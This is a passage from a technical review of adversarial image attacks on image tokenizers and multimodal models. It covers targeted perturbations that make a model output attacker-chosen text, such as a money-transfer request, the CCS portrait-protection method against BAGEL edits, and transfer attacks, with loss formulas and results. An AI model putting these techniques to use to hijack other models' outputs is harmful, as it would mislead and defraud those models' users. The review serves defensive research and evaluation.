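Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, designed a control for this. Their main attack pushes each vector towards the nearest boundary and keeps pushing once it is across. The control is identical except that it stops pushing a vector as soon as its token changes. They ran both on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions, using four tokenizers. Two of these were UniTok and MedITok, which has the same architecture but learned from medical images. A simple classifier then tried to detect disease from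 the tokens. Its score, the AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance:

| Tokenizer, at 2/255 | Attack | Tokens changed (%) | Distance moved | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | None | – | – | 0.907 |
| UniTok | Control | 99.0 | 11.3 | 0.886 |
| UniTok | Main attack | 99.0 | 22.8 | 0.721 |
| MedITok | None | – | – | 0.919 |
| MedITok | Control | 99.3 | 21.6 | 0.868 |
| MedITok | Main attack | 98.6 | 50.2 | 0.239 |

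They also tried both attacks on LLaVA-Med, a medical model with MedITok as its encoder. They used it only to answer questions in text. The test used 99 questions about the type of scan or the body part, all of which the model answered correctly for the unaltered images. At 8/255, both attacks changed every token, but the model answered 98% of the questions correctly under the control and 1% under the main attack. Random noise changed about three-quarters of the tokens and also left 98% of the answers correct. Under the main attack, LLaVA-Med identified as benign all six lesions that it had previously recognised as malignant.

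Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on how far the features move past the boundary. The language model never receives the features, so the likely reason is that larger movements end at codebook entries with less similar meanings. But distance doesn't fully explain the harm. On another tokenizer, LlamaGen VQ-16, the main attack moved the features twice as far as the control, yet the AUC was only 0.028 below its clean value. That tokenizer rescales vectors before looking up the nearest entry, which may have removed part of the movement. The budgets are hard to compare with those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues because Loughzali and colleagues report applying them to images scaled from −1 to 1, where 2/255 would be a single brightness step.

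### Borrowing another picture's tokens

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' targeted attack matches a target image's features without using the language model. After they ran it for 2,000 iterations at 4/255, UniTok-MLLM described a train at a station as a panda in a zoo enclosure, a bowl of fruit as a Samoyed dog, and a motorcyclist as a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower.

With access to the whole model, the attacker could choose the exact words as well. A photograph of a pedestrian at a crossing produced "Please transfer money to this account 123456789", and one of a tennis player produced advice to sell stocks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues show only a few selected examples of either attack and give no success rate for captions, so it's unclear how often either would work on an arbitrary photograph.

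### Retraining the encoder

The defence that Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose is a form of adversarial training that needs no labels. It looks for encoder weights θ that solve

minimize over θ the average over images x of: max over δ of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀)‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. At each training step, APGD runs for ten steps to find a perturbation that moves the features as far as possible from where the original encoder would have put those of the clean image. The encoder's weights then change to bring the features back. The codebook, the decoder and the language model stay as they were. Training lasts for one pass through ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs.

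Quantisation helps here because the new features don't have to match the old ones exactly. Any feature nearest to the same entry gives the same token. In the earlier example, an encoder that returns 0.13 instead of 0.10 still leads to the same token.

The next table gives results against end-to-end attacks. Classification results are averaged over Imagenette, ImageNet and Caltech101, using UniTok without a language model. Question-answering results are averaged over the three tests above, using UniTok-MLLM.

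| Budget in training | Classification: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Questions: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

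Training at 8/255 lowers the score on clean questions by 7.8 points and raises it by 37.1 points under attack at 2/255. Larger training budgets add almost nothing. In the caption examples, the retrained model kept describing the original picture under both kinds of targeted attack. Results for attack budgets above 4/255 are tokenizer-only. The encoder trained at 8/255 averaged 53.6% on the questions under attack at 8/255 and 37.1% at 16/255.

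Some of the tokenizer-only results seem to overstate robustness. On GQA, that encoder scored 65.4% on clean images and the same under the tokenizer-only attack at 2/255 and 4/255. For TiTok, the same kind of training reduced the average number of changed tokens to 0.0. But the end-to-end attack lowered the GQA score to 48.4% at 2/255. It must have changed tokens to do this, because they are UniTok-MLLM's only input from the image. The tokenizer-only attack evidently missed these perturbations, so the end-to-end results are more reliable.

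Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training of a whole TiTok classifier, including the codebook. That classifier did better on its own task, Imagenette, scoring 79.4% against 64.4% at 2/255. But when they put its tokenizer back into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on two image-retrieval tests fell from about 70% to 31.8% and 15.2%. Retraining only the encoder kept it around 58% to 60%. They describe the larger drop as overfitting to the training task. Changing the codebook may also have caused much of it, because FuseLIP had learned to read the old entries. Retraining only the encoder also took less than half as long per image.

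Loughzali and colleagues had much less success with a defence adapted from this one. At 8/255, it raised UniTok's AUC on tokens from 0.409 to 0.653, but MedITok's only from 0.104 to 0.125. An attack that used a straight-through estimator then cut the AUC to about zero on every tokenizer with a learned codebook, measured with a classifier applied to the decoded image. The original method held up against straight-through attacks in the table above, and Loughzali and colleagues trained on 128 images with a different loss, so their result doesn't refute it. It shows that a version trained against one kind of attack can fail completely against another.

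### What happens to generation

When UniTok-MLLM generates a picture from a text prompt alone, it encodes no image, so an altered photograph can't affect the result. A shared tokenizer exposes generation to attack only when the request includes the altered photograph, as in an edit. Bhagwatkar et al. and Loughzali et al. examined reconstruction, in which a decoder turns the altered tokens straight back into a picture, but neither group measured edits.

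The published reconstructions are only examples, but the damage to them varied with the tokenizer. After 2,500 iterations of the tokenizer-only attack, TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's were still easy to recognise, even though the attack was about equally effective against classifiers built on the two. UniTok's reconstructions also depended on the attacker's aim. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched the features of a target image, the reconstruction became more like that image and UniTok misclassified it too. When they used an end-to-end attack to force a wrong class label, the reconstruction still looked like the original.

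Loughzali and colleagues tested attacks on medical images. At 2/255, their main attack lowered the AUC of a classifier reading UniTok's tokens from 0.907 to 0.721, while the AUC of a classifier reading the decoded image fell only from 0.946 to 0.921. An attack that used the correct diagnosis and targeted the second classifier had the opposite effect, driving the AUC on decoded images to 0.000 and leaving the AUC on tokens at 0.764. That result may reflect the classifier's weakness more than damage to the picture, because small changes made directly to its input, without a tokenizer, also reduced its AUC to zero. So, at least at small budgets, a perturbation can spoil the reading of an image without spoiling the decoded picture. At 8/255, the main attack visibly degraded the decoded pictures. LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference on which lower is better, rose from 0.042 to 0.347 for UniTok's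 X-rays.

Whether retraining the encoder harms generation is also unmeasured. Text-to-image results should stay the same, because generating from text uses the language model, the codebook and the decoder, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed none of these. Edits may change, because they start from the tokens the encoder assigns to the input image. The retrained encoder must assign different tokens to some clean images, since it scores lower on them even though everything after it is unchanged.

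*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) identifies the same risk, that changing how an encoder assigns codes can harm the model that generates from them. For the original UniTok, Ma and colleagues report a reconstruction error (rFID, lower is better) of 0.38 and a gFID of 2.5 for generated images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report neither score for the retrained version. Even a good rFID would not show that the retrained version still generates well, since *Rethinking the Objectives of Vector-Quantized Tokenizers for Image Synthesis* (2022) found that better reconstruction does not necessarily lead to better generated images. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) trains a tokenizer for robustness with generation in mind, but against disturbances in the latent codes, not adversarial changes to pixels.

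The watermarking paper avoids the risk by retraining a copy of the encoder, which it uses only to detect watermarks, and keeping the original for generation. A UMM could similarly use a robust encoder for answering questions and the original for editing, but an altered photograph could still spoil the edit.

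## What happens in a model with two image encoders?

A model with one shared image tokenizer receives an altered photograph in a single encoding. BAGEL has two image encoders, a ViT and a VAE, and its language model receives the photograph in both encodings when a user asks for an edit. Tan and colleagues wanted to stop strangers from editing people's portraits with such models. They found that disturbing one encoder seldom prevented an edit, so their method, Cross-Branch Conflict as a Shield (CCS), disturbs both and also makes the two encodings less alike. Nearly all their measurements concern editing, but they also had BAGEL describe some of the altered images. They attribute its wrong descriptions to the disagreement between the encodings.

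### Two encodings of one portrait

Suppose a user gives BAGEL a 512 × 512 portrait and asks it to put an umbrella in the person's hand. The ViT cuts the portrait into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, about 37 along each side, and computes 1,152 features for each patch, as *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) describes. BAGEL's connector then converts each patch's features into a list of 3,584 numbers, the format the language model uses.

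The VAE shrinks the same portrait eightfold in each direction, to a 64 × 64 grid with 16 numbers at each position. According to Deng and colleagues, BAGEL then groups the positions into 2 × 2 blocks and converts each block into the language model's format as well. The portrait becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 VAE tokens and somewhat more ViT tokens, all in one sequence with the words of the request.

BAGEL's language model has two full sets of weights, which Deng and colleagues call experts. The understanding expert processes the words and the ViT tokens, and the generation expert processes the VAE tokens. In every layer, an attention step lets tokens draw on earlier ones, including those the other expert processes. To produce the edited picture, BAGEL starts from random noise and changes it over a series of steps. At each step, it uses both encodings of the portrait to predict a velocity, the direction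 in which the noisy picture should change next.

The model therefore has two sources of information about the person's face when it makes an edit. Tan and colleagues think this is why earlier protective methods fail on BAGEL. Methods designed against diffusion models mainly disturb the VAE tokens and leave the ViT tokens usable, while attacks on vision-language models do the reverse. In either case, the model can complete the edit using the intact encoding.

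### How CCS alters a portrait

CCS adds up three losses and uses PGD to raise the total:

L = 10 · L_VAE + 0.2 · L_ViT + 1 · L_conflict.

L_VAE is the average cosine distance between the VAE tokens of the original portrait and those of the altered one, and L_ViT is the same distance for the ViT tokens. L_conflict is the agreement between the two encodings of the original portrait minus the agreement between those of the altered portrait, so it rises as agreement between the altered portrait's encodings falls. PGD takes 100 steps with a budget of 8/255 and an empty prompt.

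The multipliers 10, 0.2 and 1 matter because the three losses compete for the same pixels. Suppose that, for one colour value, the VAE distance has a slope of 0.01, the ViT distance a slope of −0.1 and the conflict loss a slope of −0.05. The slope of the total is

10 × 0.01 + 0.2 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.03.

This is positive, so PGD raises the colour value, although lowering it would have increased the other two losses.

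The conflict loss may also help with the first step, because the agreement between the encodings usually has a nonzero gradient at the unaltered portrait, where the gradients of the two distances are zero. Tan and colleagues don't mention the random noise that is normally added to avoid zero gradients at the start.

### What CKA measures

The conflict loss measures agreement with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of features arrange the same items, which here are positions in the picture. The ViT and VAE grids differ in size, so CCS first resizes both to 16 × 16, which gives 256 positions in each encoding. Changing this grid size barely changed the results.

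CKA computes how similar every position is to every other position within each encoding, then compares the two resulting tables. The score is high if, for example, patches of hair resemble one another and differ from patches of background in both encodings. Comparing the encodings number by number would be meaningless, because the seventh number in a ViT token has no particular connection with the seventh number in a VAE token.

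Let X hold the ViT tokens and Y the VAE tokens, with one row for each position, and shift each column so that it averages zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If each token has only one feature, X and Y are just lists of numbers, and the formula becomes

CKA(x, y) = (x · y)² / ((x · x) × (y · y)).

For a picture with three positions, some possible results are:

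| ViT features | VAE features | x · y | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, −1] | [1, 0, −1] | 2 | 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 |
| [1, 0, −1] | [1, −1, 0] | 1 | 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25 |
| [1, 0, −1] | [1, −2, 1] | 0 | 0 / (2 × 6) = 0 |
| [1, −2, 1] | [1, −2, 1] | 6 | 36 / (6 × 6) = 1 |

Suppose the first row is the original picture. In the third row, an attack has moved the VAE features so that they no longer agree at all with the ViT features, which are unchanged. In the last row, the attack has moved both sets of features to the same new arrangement, so they agree perfectly again. Low agreement and large shifts are therefore separate aims, and CCS needs a loss for each.

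Some changes also have no effect on CKA. If the ViT features went from [1, 0, −1] to [−1, 0, 1], the score against [1, 0, −1] would still be 1, because the formula squares the product. The cosine distance for the first and last positions would be 2, the maximum.

The absolute CKA score is hard to interpret when tokens have many features, because even unrelated data can score high. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with n positions and p features, CKA is roughly p / (p + n). With 256 positions and 3,584 features, that is about 0.93. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, so unrelated encoders would normally score lower. Even so, the change in BAGEL's CKA between the original and altered picture is easier to interpret than either value alone.

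### What happened to the edits

Tan and colleagues took four portraits each of 20 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. They optimised the perturbations on BAGEL and then had it edit the altered portraits. For comparison, they also tried VEAttack, the feature-level attack on ViT encoders, and five methods designed to protect pictures from diffusion models (AdvDM, PhotoGuard, Mist, PID and VAC).

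The two most important measures are the identity score and Und-Score. The identity score compares the face in the edited picture with the face in the original portrait, and a lower score means less resemblance. Und-Score checks whether the edit followed the instruction. A separate language model splits the instruction into yes-or-no questions. For "The person is holding a bouquet of flowers", one question might be "Is the person holding flowers?" BAGEL's understanding branch then answers the questions about the edited picture, and the score is the percentage of yes answers.

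For Und-Score, BAGEL judges only the finished edit. Although "Und" stands for "understanding", the score does not measure how well BAGEL describes the protected portrait. BAGEL might describe a portrait wrongly and still produce an edit that scores 100. If the perturbation ruined only the VAE tokens, it might also produce an edit that scores 0 despite describing the protected portrait perfectly.

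The table shows results for two of the four instructions. The first was for a smile and a book with "BAGEL" on its cover, and the second was for the bouquet. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Method | Encoder mainly disturbed | Identity, book | Und-Score, book | Identity, flowers | Und-Score, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 | 100.00 | 0.68 | 97.92 |
| AdvDM | VAE | 0.36 | 87.75 | 0.49 | 90.00 |
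| PhotoGuard | VAE | 0.20 | 79.75 | 0.30 | 81.67 |
| Mist | VAE | 0.19 | 64.25 | 0.29 | 64.58 |
| PID | VAE | 0.17 | 70.00 | 0.23 | 70.83 |
| VAC | VAE | 0.32 | 96.50 | 0.52 | 90.30 |
| VEAttack | ViT | 0.29 | 98.50 | 0.58 | 96.67 |
| CCS | Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.67 |

CCS did far better than the others, with an average Und-Score of 2.30 across all four instructions, compared with 58.85 for Mist, the next best. Its edited pictures had severe distortions or no longer looked like the person. An identity score of exactly 0.00 probably means that the software often found no face to compare.

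The other two instructions put the person on a rainy street with an umbrella and next to the Eiffel Tower. Even without protection, the identity score was only 0.15 for both, so protection had little resemblance left to remove. CCS's reported Und-Score of 0.04% for the umbrella also looks wrong, because most of the other scores for that instruction fit a total of 320 answers, and a single yes out of 320 would be 0.31%. The 0.04 may be a fraction, meaning 4%, which would raise the average from 2.30 to about 3.3 and leave the ranking unchanged.

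Tan and colleagues also report FID, which measures how much the edits of altered portraits, taken as a set, differ from the edits of clean ones. CCS averaged 466, compared with 204 for Mist. Clean portraits should score close to zero by this definition, but they scored between 59 and 100, so some of the reported difference doesn't come from the protection. The gap between CCS and the other methods is still much too large to be explained by this.

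Results were similar on CelebA-HQ, another face dataset, where the Und-Score for CCS ranged from 1.00 to 2.50 across the four instructions. A test with 50 randomly generated instructions also gave low identity scores and Und-Scores. For pictures without faces, such as cars and street views, Tan and colleagues show examples of failed edits but give no scores. The protection was much weaker on InternVL-U and after JPEG compression.

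### Which losses do the work

Tan and colleagues also removed some of the losses and changed the multipliers of others. The first three rows of the table below are for the book instruction. The researchers don't say which instruction they used for the other rows. The table is based on the assumption that they left the other multipliers at their usual values.

| VAE | ViT | Conflict | Identity | Und-Score |
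|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 96.50 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.31 | 43.68 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.49 | 76.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 2.75 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.00 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 29.50 |

On its own, the conflict loss hardly protected the portraits, since BAGEL still met 96.5% of the requirements, but adding it to the other two losses lowered the Und-Score from 43.68 to 0.00. Tan and colleagues suggest that without it, the ViT and VAE tokens may shift together and remain compatible, as in the last row of the CKA example. Alternatively, the conflict loss may push the VAE tokens in a more damaging direction. Tan and colleagues don't report how far each encoding moved in each run, so either explanation could be true.

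The VAE loss is important for stopping edits. With its multiplier at 0, the Und-Score was 76.00, and the edited faces resembled the originals as much as they did without protection. The ViT loss contributed almost nothing. Without it, the Und-Score was 1.25, and raising its multiplier to 5 weakened the protection, increasing the score to 29.50.

Competition for pixels probably explains this. In the earlier example, a ViT multiplier of 5 changes the total slope to

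10 × 0.01 + 5 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.45.

PGD now lowers the colour value, which moves the ViT tokens further and the VAE tokens less. If that happens at many pixels, the VAE encoding keeps more of the detail that BAGEL needs for the edit.

BAGEL's training also helps explain why disturbing only the ViT tokens does so little to an edit. To prepare the model for a sampling technique, Deng and colleagues left out the ViT tokens with probability 0.5 and the clean VAE tokens with probability 0.1 during training. Much of BAGEL's training therefore involved producing pictures without ViT tokens. When Deng and colleagues removed these tokens from the finished model, its score barely changed on GEdit-Bench, a test of everyday edits, but fell by 16% on a test of edits that require reasoning about the picture. Adding a book or a bouquet is an everyday edit, so VEAttack may have disturbed tokens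 that BAGEL hardly needed.

The ablations don't test CCS with the VAE loss alone, which would be a useful comparison. The claim that disturbing one encoder isn't enough rests mainly on methods that other researchers designed for different models. The closest run set the ViT multiplier to 0 and prevented nearly all edits, but its conflict loss still depends on the ViT tokens, so the perturbation may have changed them too.

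### Disturbances that fade in later layers

To find out why single-encoder attacks fail, Tan and colleagues traced how VEAttack, which targets the ViT, and VAC, which targets the VAE, affect BAGEL. Both attacks lowered the CKA between the encodings. In the language model's middle layers, the similarity between the ViT and VAE tokens still differed clearly from that of a clean portrait, but the difference shrank in later layers. The attacks also affected the predicted velocity more at some steps of image generation than at others. CCS changed the generation expert's internal states more, and these changes lasted through more of the layers.

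Tan and colleagues suggest that this fading may explain why single-encoder attacks fail to stop edits. But VAC was the weakest of the five VAE methods, with the highest Und-Score on all four instructions, so the disturbance from a stronger method such as Mist or PID might fade less. A return to normal similarity also doesn't prove that BAGEL has recovered the right information. In the last row of the CKA example, the two encodings agree perfectly, but both differ from the original.

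The fading is even weaker evidence about descriptions, because Tan and colleagues studied how BAGEL generates pictures and did not measure whether the disturbance reaches the internal states from which it produces words. In LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which only output text, VEAttack's disturbance does get through the language model, since it ruins the captions. BAGEL might therefore edit a VEAttack-altered portrait almost normally and still describe it wrongly.

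### Does BAGEL use the VAE to describe an image?

The only evidence on descriptions is a single figure, which gives examples such as "toy dinosaur" but no failure rate. Tan and colleagues infer from these examples that disrupting the agreement between the encodings can also protect an image from being understood. The disagreement could affect a description directly only if BAGEL had both encodings while writing it.

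BAGEL's design allows this in sequences that mix text and images, but only if the code adds the VAE tokens to the sequence. The code generally leaves them out for a simple question about a photograph.

The clearest evidence is in a copy of BAGEL's model code that accompanies a demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software. The code has a function called "chat", which a comment marks as for evaluation. For each image, the function runs only the ViT, never the VAE, and stores the result. It then adds the user's question and generates text with the understanding expert.

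vLLM, a program for running language models, goes further. It supports BAGEL only for text answers and doesn't load the VAE, the layers that connect it to the language model, or the generation expert. Anyone who uses BAGEL this way gets descriptions from a model that has only one image encoder.

Researchers who have built on BAGEL describe it the same way. *Uni-cot* (2025) says it uses the ViT to answer questions about images and interpret scenes. In *OmniTaskonomy*, training examples with image input and text output use only the ViT features and the instruction, while examples with image output use both encodings. Training on these image-output examples can change the ViT's weights, so generation may influence how the ViT encodes images, but the weights are fixed by the time anyone attacks the finished model.

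*BAGEL Code Walkthrough*, a third-party guide, shows that another part of BAGEL's software has separate switches for adding an image through the VAE and through the ViT. Tan and colleagues don't say which part of the software produced the descriptions in the figure. If they used this part with both switches on, the VAE tokens could have affected the text.

*Unify-Agent* (2026) presents an image generator, similar in design to BAGEL, that deliberately uses both encoders. It looks up reference pictures and writes a detailed description of the picture it is about to produce, with access to both the ViT and the VAE tokens of the reference pictures as it writes. In such a system, a conflict between the two encodings could directly affect the text. The ViT would still matter a great deal, since removing it substantially lowered the system's performance.

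### Why the descriptions went wrong

If BAGEL wrote "toy dinosaur" using only the ViT tokens, the shift in those tokens directly caused the error. The language model had no VAE tokens to compare them with, so the disagreement between the two sets couldn't have affected the text. CCS calculated CKA while altering the image, but BAGEL doesn't calculate it when answering a question.

The CKA example shows the same thing. The ViT features in the third row are those of the original picture, so a description based on them would still be correct even though the agreement is zero. In the last row, the agreement is perfect but the ViT features have changed, so the description could easily be wrong. Even a model that used both encodings could describe an image wrongly when the encodings agreed. If both encoders received a photograph of a cat instead of the portrait, their encodings would agree as much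 as usual, and BAGEL would describe a cat.

The conflict loss may still have contributed to the error indirectly. PGD can lower CKA by moving the ViT tokens, the VAE tokens or both, and changing a pixel usually affects both encoders. Since the ViT loss has a multiplier of only 0.2, the conflict loss might even have moved the ViT tokens more than the ViT loss did. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The VAE loss could also have moved them as a side effect, because a perturbation optimized against one encoder may disturb the other.

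Tan and colleagues report that raising the multiplier on the VAE loss improves the protection against editing but disturbs the understanding branch less, so the VAE loss probably didn't cause most of the errors in the descriptions. If changes to the VAE tokens were causing them, a higher multiplier should disturb that branch more. The remark fits better with the losses competing for pixels, so that more weight on the VAE loss leaves less of the perturbation to disturb the ViT. It's weak evidence, however, because the results published with it are identity scores and Und-Scores, neither of which measures descriptions.

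A direct test would run PGD separately with the ViT loss, the conflict loss, the VAE loss and all three combined, using the same images, budget and number of steps. Random noise would serve as a control. BAGEL would then describe every altered image with the VAE switched off, and researchers would score its descriptions using human-written captions or factual questions. They would also record how far each image's ViT tokens had moved and how much CKA had fallen.

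If the errors depend on how far the ViT tokens shift, images with large shifts should get bad descriptions whether their CKA is high or low. If the conflict loss makes the shift more harmful, images made with that loss should get worse descriptions than other images with equally large shifts. With the VAE switched off, that difference could only come from the direction of the shift.

A second test could show whether disagreement matters when BAGEL has both encodings, as it may in a long editing session. The researchers would give it the ViT tokens of the original portrait with the VAE tokens of the altered one, and then the reverse. If BAGEL described the portrait wrongly only in the second case, the ViT shift would be enough to explain the errors. If it also went wrong with the original ViT tokens, the altered VAE tokens must be affecting the text. To separate the effect of the disagreement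 from that of the altered VAE tokens, the researchers could give BAGEL those VAE tokens with no ViT tokens. If the description improved without the correct ViT tokens, that would be good evidence that the conflict itself was causing errors.

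## Does the same altered image fool other models and other tasks?

An image optimised on a surrogate model is useful to an attacker only if it also works on the model that someone actually uses. Tan and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over in this way, which is called transfer, between two unified models.

### From BAGEL to InternVL-U

They optimised portraits on BAGEL with their method, CCS, then had InternVL-U edit the same files. Lower scores mean better protection:

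| Model that edited the portraits | Budget | Identity | Und-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BAGEL | 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| InternVL-U | 8/255 | 0.23 | 81.23 |
| InternVL-U | 16/255 | 0.18 | 79.0 |

InternVL-U still met about four-fifths of the editing instruction's requirements at double the usual budget. Tan and colleagues conclude that CCS keeps a measurable protective effect, but they give no scores for InternVL-U on unaltered portraits, so the size of the effect is unknown.

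The paper doesn't name the instruction used for this test. It was probably the one about the book, the only instruction for which BAGEL's Und-Score was zero at 8/255. With that instruction, clean portraits on BAGEL scored 0.48 for resemblance and 100 on Und-Score. If InternVL-U edits clean portraits about as well as BAGEL does, which is a guess, CCS halved the resemblance but left most of the instruction fulfilled. The table itself only allows a comparison between the two budgets, and doubling the budget changed little.

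The scores also measure edits rather than descriptions. The VAE loss accounted for most of the effect on BAGEL, but InternVL-U's language model receives only ViT features of an input image, so a perturbation made this way may be badly suited to changing its descriptions. Tan and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to differences in the models' encoders, in how they combine features and in how they generate images, but no experiment separates these causes. CCS, as they describe it, also uses a single surrogate and none of the usual techniques for improving transfer, so the result doesn't show that transfer between UMMs is hard.

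### Why an image fools a second model

The simplest reason for transfer is that two models use the same encoder. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, ran several targeted attacks on vision-language models that only output text. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated captions and used a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images for which GPT-4 judged that the victim had described the target:

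| Attack | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 9.9 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Chain of Attack | 80.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 42.4 | 10.6 |
| MF-ii | 82.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 15.6 |
| SGHA-Attack | 94.7 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 73.4 |

BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use the same large encoder, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. Each attack worked almost equally well on all three, even though BLIP-2 has a different language model from the other two.

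The three models are too similar to show how much the layers connecting the encoder to the language model matter. Wang and colleagues present the models as having different connectors, but *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) lists a Q-Former in all three. A Q-Former is a small network that condenses the encoder's features into a short sequence. MiniGPT-4 only adds a linear layer after it.

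Wang and colleagues call these tests black-box, but their settings for different encoder sizes suggest that the surrogate was usually the same type of encoder as the victim's. The same is probably true of their test on UniDiffuser, a diffusion model that both captions images and generates them from text. UniDiffuser is a UMM only in a loose sense, since it doesn't answer questions about images. SGHA-Attack made it describe the target for 89.4% of images. This is direct evidence that an attacker can control what an image-generating model describes, but weak evidence that the attack transfers to an unfamiliar encoder, because UniDiffuser reads images with a public CLIP encoder.

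LLaVA-NeXT was much harder to fool than LLaVA. Its encoder is a version of the same CLIP model that takes images 336 pixels wide, and its language model is over five times as large. Resolution could explain part of the difference. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 and lowers the next by 8, the changes cancel when the model halves the image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels. Patch size matters too, because a pattern that fits inside Janus-Pro's 16-pixel patches straddles the borders of BAGEL's 14-pixel ones.

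Li, Yang and colleagues ran a test in which no open victim used the surrogate's encoder. Their untargeted attack, MABA, used one CLIP ViT-L/14 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. GPT-4o scored how well each caption agreed in meaning with captions written by people, from 0 to 100:

| Model (text output only) | Image encoder | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP, unchanged | 63.65 | 16.39 |
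| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | EVA-CLIP, retrained | 77.26 | 56.14 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SigLIP, retrained | 81.97 | 43.02 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | SigLIP, retrained | 73.94 | 26.69 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | SigLIP, retrained | 79.56 | 29.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen's own ViT, retrained | 80.47 | 26.88 |
| InternVL3-8B | InternViT, retrained | 79.82 | 27.17 |

The three SigLIP models are the closest stand-ins here for Janus-Pro and BAGEL, which also use retrained SigLIP-type encoders. An image altered using a public CLIP model badly damaged all three models' captions, but the amount of damage varied widely. Encoders with a shared starting point can evidently differ in vulnerability once developers have retrained them.

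BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 differ even more, although both started from EVA-CLIP. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that training more of a model makes it more robust. But the BLIP-2 model tested was fine-tuned to caption photographs from COCO, the dataset used in the test, so it may also be better at producing a plausible caption from a damaged encoding.

The size of the language model made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL scored about the same under attack with 3 billion parameters as with 72 billion, presumably because a larger language model still has to work from the same damaged features. The largest InternVL3 models, which have a 6-billion-parameter image encoder instead of a 300-million-parameter one, resisted better. Li, Yang and colleagues credit the encoder's size, but the reason could equally be that the larger encoder is less like the CLIP surrogate.

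An image altered to fool CLIP can also disturb SigLIP, and one likely reason is that both were trained in similar ways on captioned pictures. Li, Yang and colleagues looked for a common effect inside the encoders. They subtracted the average of all the patches' features from each patch's features, which leaves only the differences between patches. For example, if one feature is 5 for the dog and 1 for the sand, the average is 3 and the differences from it are +2 and −2. If an attack changes the values to 3.5 and 2.5, the average stays the same but the differences shrink to ±0.5, and the feature separates dog from sand much less clearly.

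Singular values measure the strength of the main patterns among these differences. In CLIP, EVA-CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT, every attack weakened the ten strongest patterns and strengthened the next forty, and more damaging attacks weakened the top ten more. MABA builds this effect into its loss, which pushes down the ten largest singular values in six of the surrogate's middle layers. Weaker contrasts between patches could explain why one perturbation works on several encoders, or they could just result from any successful attack.

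MABA's other component is less convincing. Li, Yang and colleagues train a projection that they describe as a substitute for the victim's unknown connector. It keeps 676 of the 768 dimensions of CLIP's image and text embeddings, chosen so that the two embeddings share as much information as possible. The attack then pushes the image's embedding away from that of its correct caption. But a real connector converts the features of many patches into a language model's format, while this projection slightly shortens a single embedding of the whole image.

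### How attackers improve transfer

A perturbation optimised on one encoder can exploit quirks of that encoder's weights. If the loss combines several encoders, a change to a pixel has to help on balance across all of them. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used five surrogates: three sizes of CLIP, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

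Their attack, MPCAttack, joins the surrogates' features into one long list. It pulls the altered image's list towards that of a target picture and away from that of the original. Let s_t be the cosine similarity to the target and s_o the similarity to the original. Apart from a factor that balances the two aims, the loss is

L = −log[exp(s_t/τ) / (exp(s_t/τ) + exp(s_o/τ))], with τ = 0.2.

At the start, s_t might be 0.3 and s_o 0.7, which gives a loss of 2.13. The loss falls to 0.69 when the two are equal and to 0.13 if they swap values. PGD lowers the loss over 300 steps with a budget of 16/255. InternVL3 writes a description of the target picture, and CLIP's part of the target combines CLIP's encoding of that text, weighted at 40%, with its encoding of the picture, weighted at 60%.

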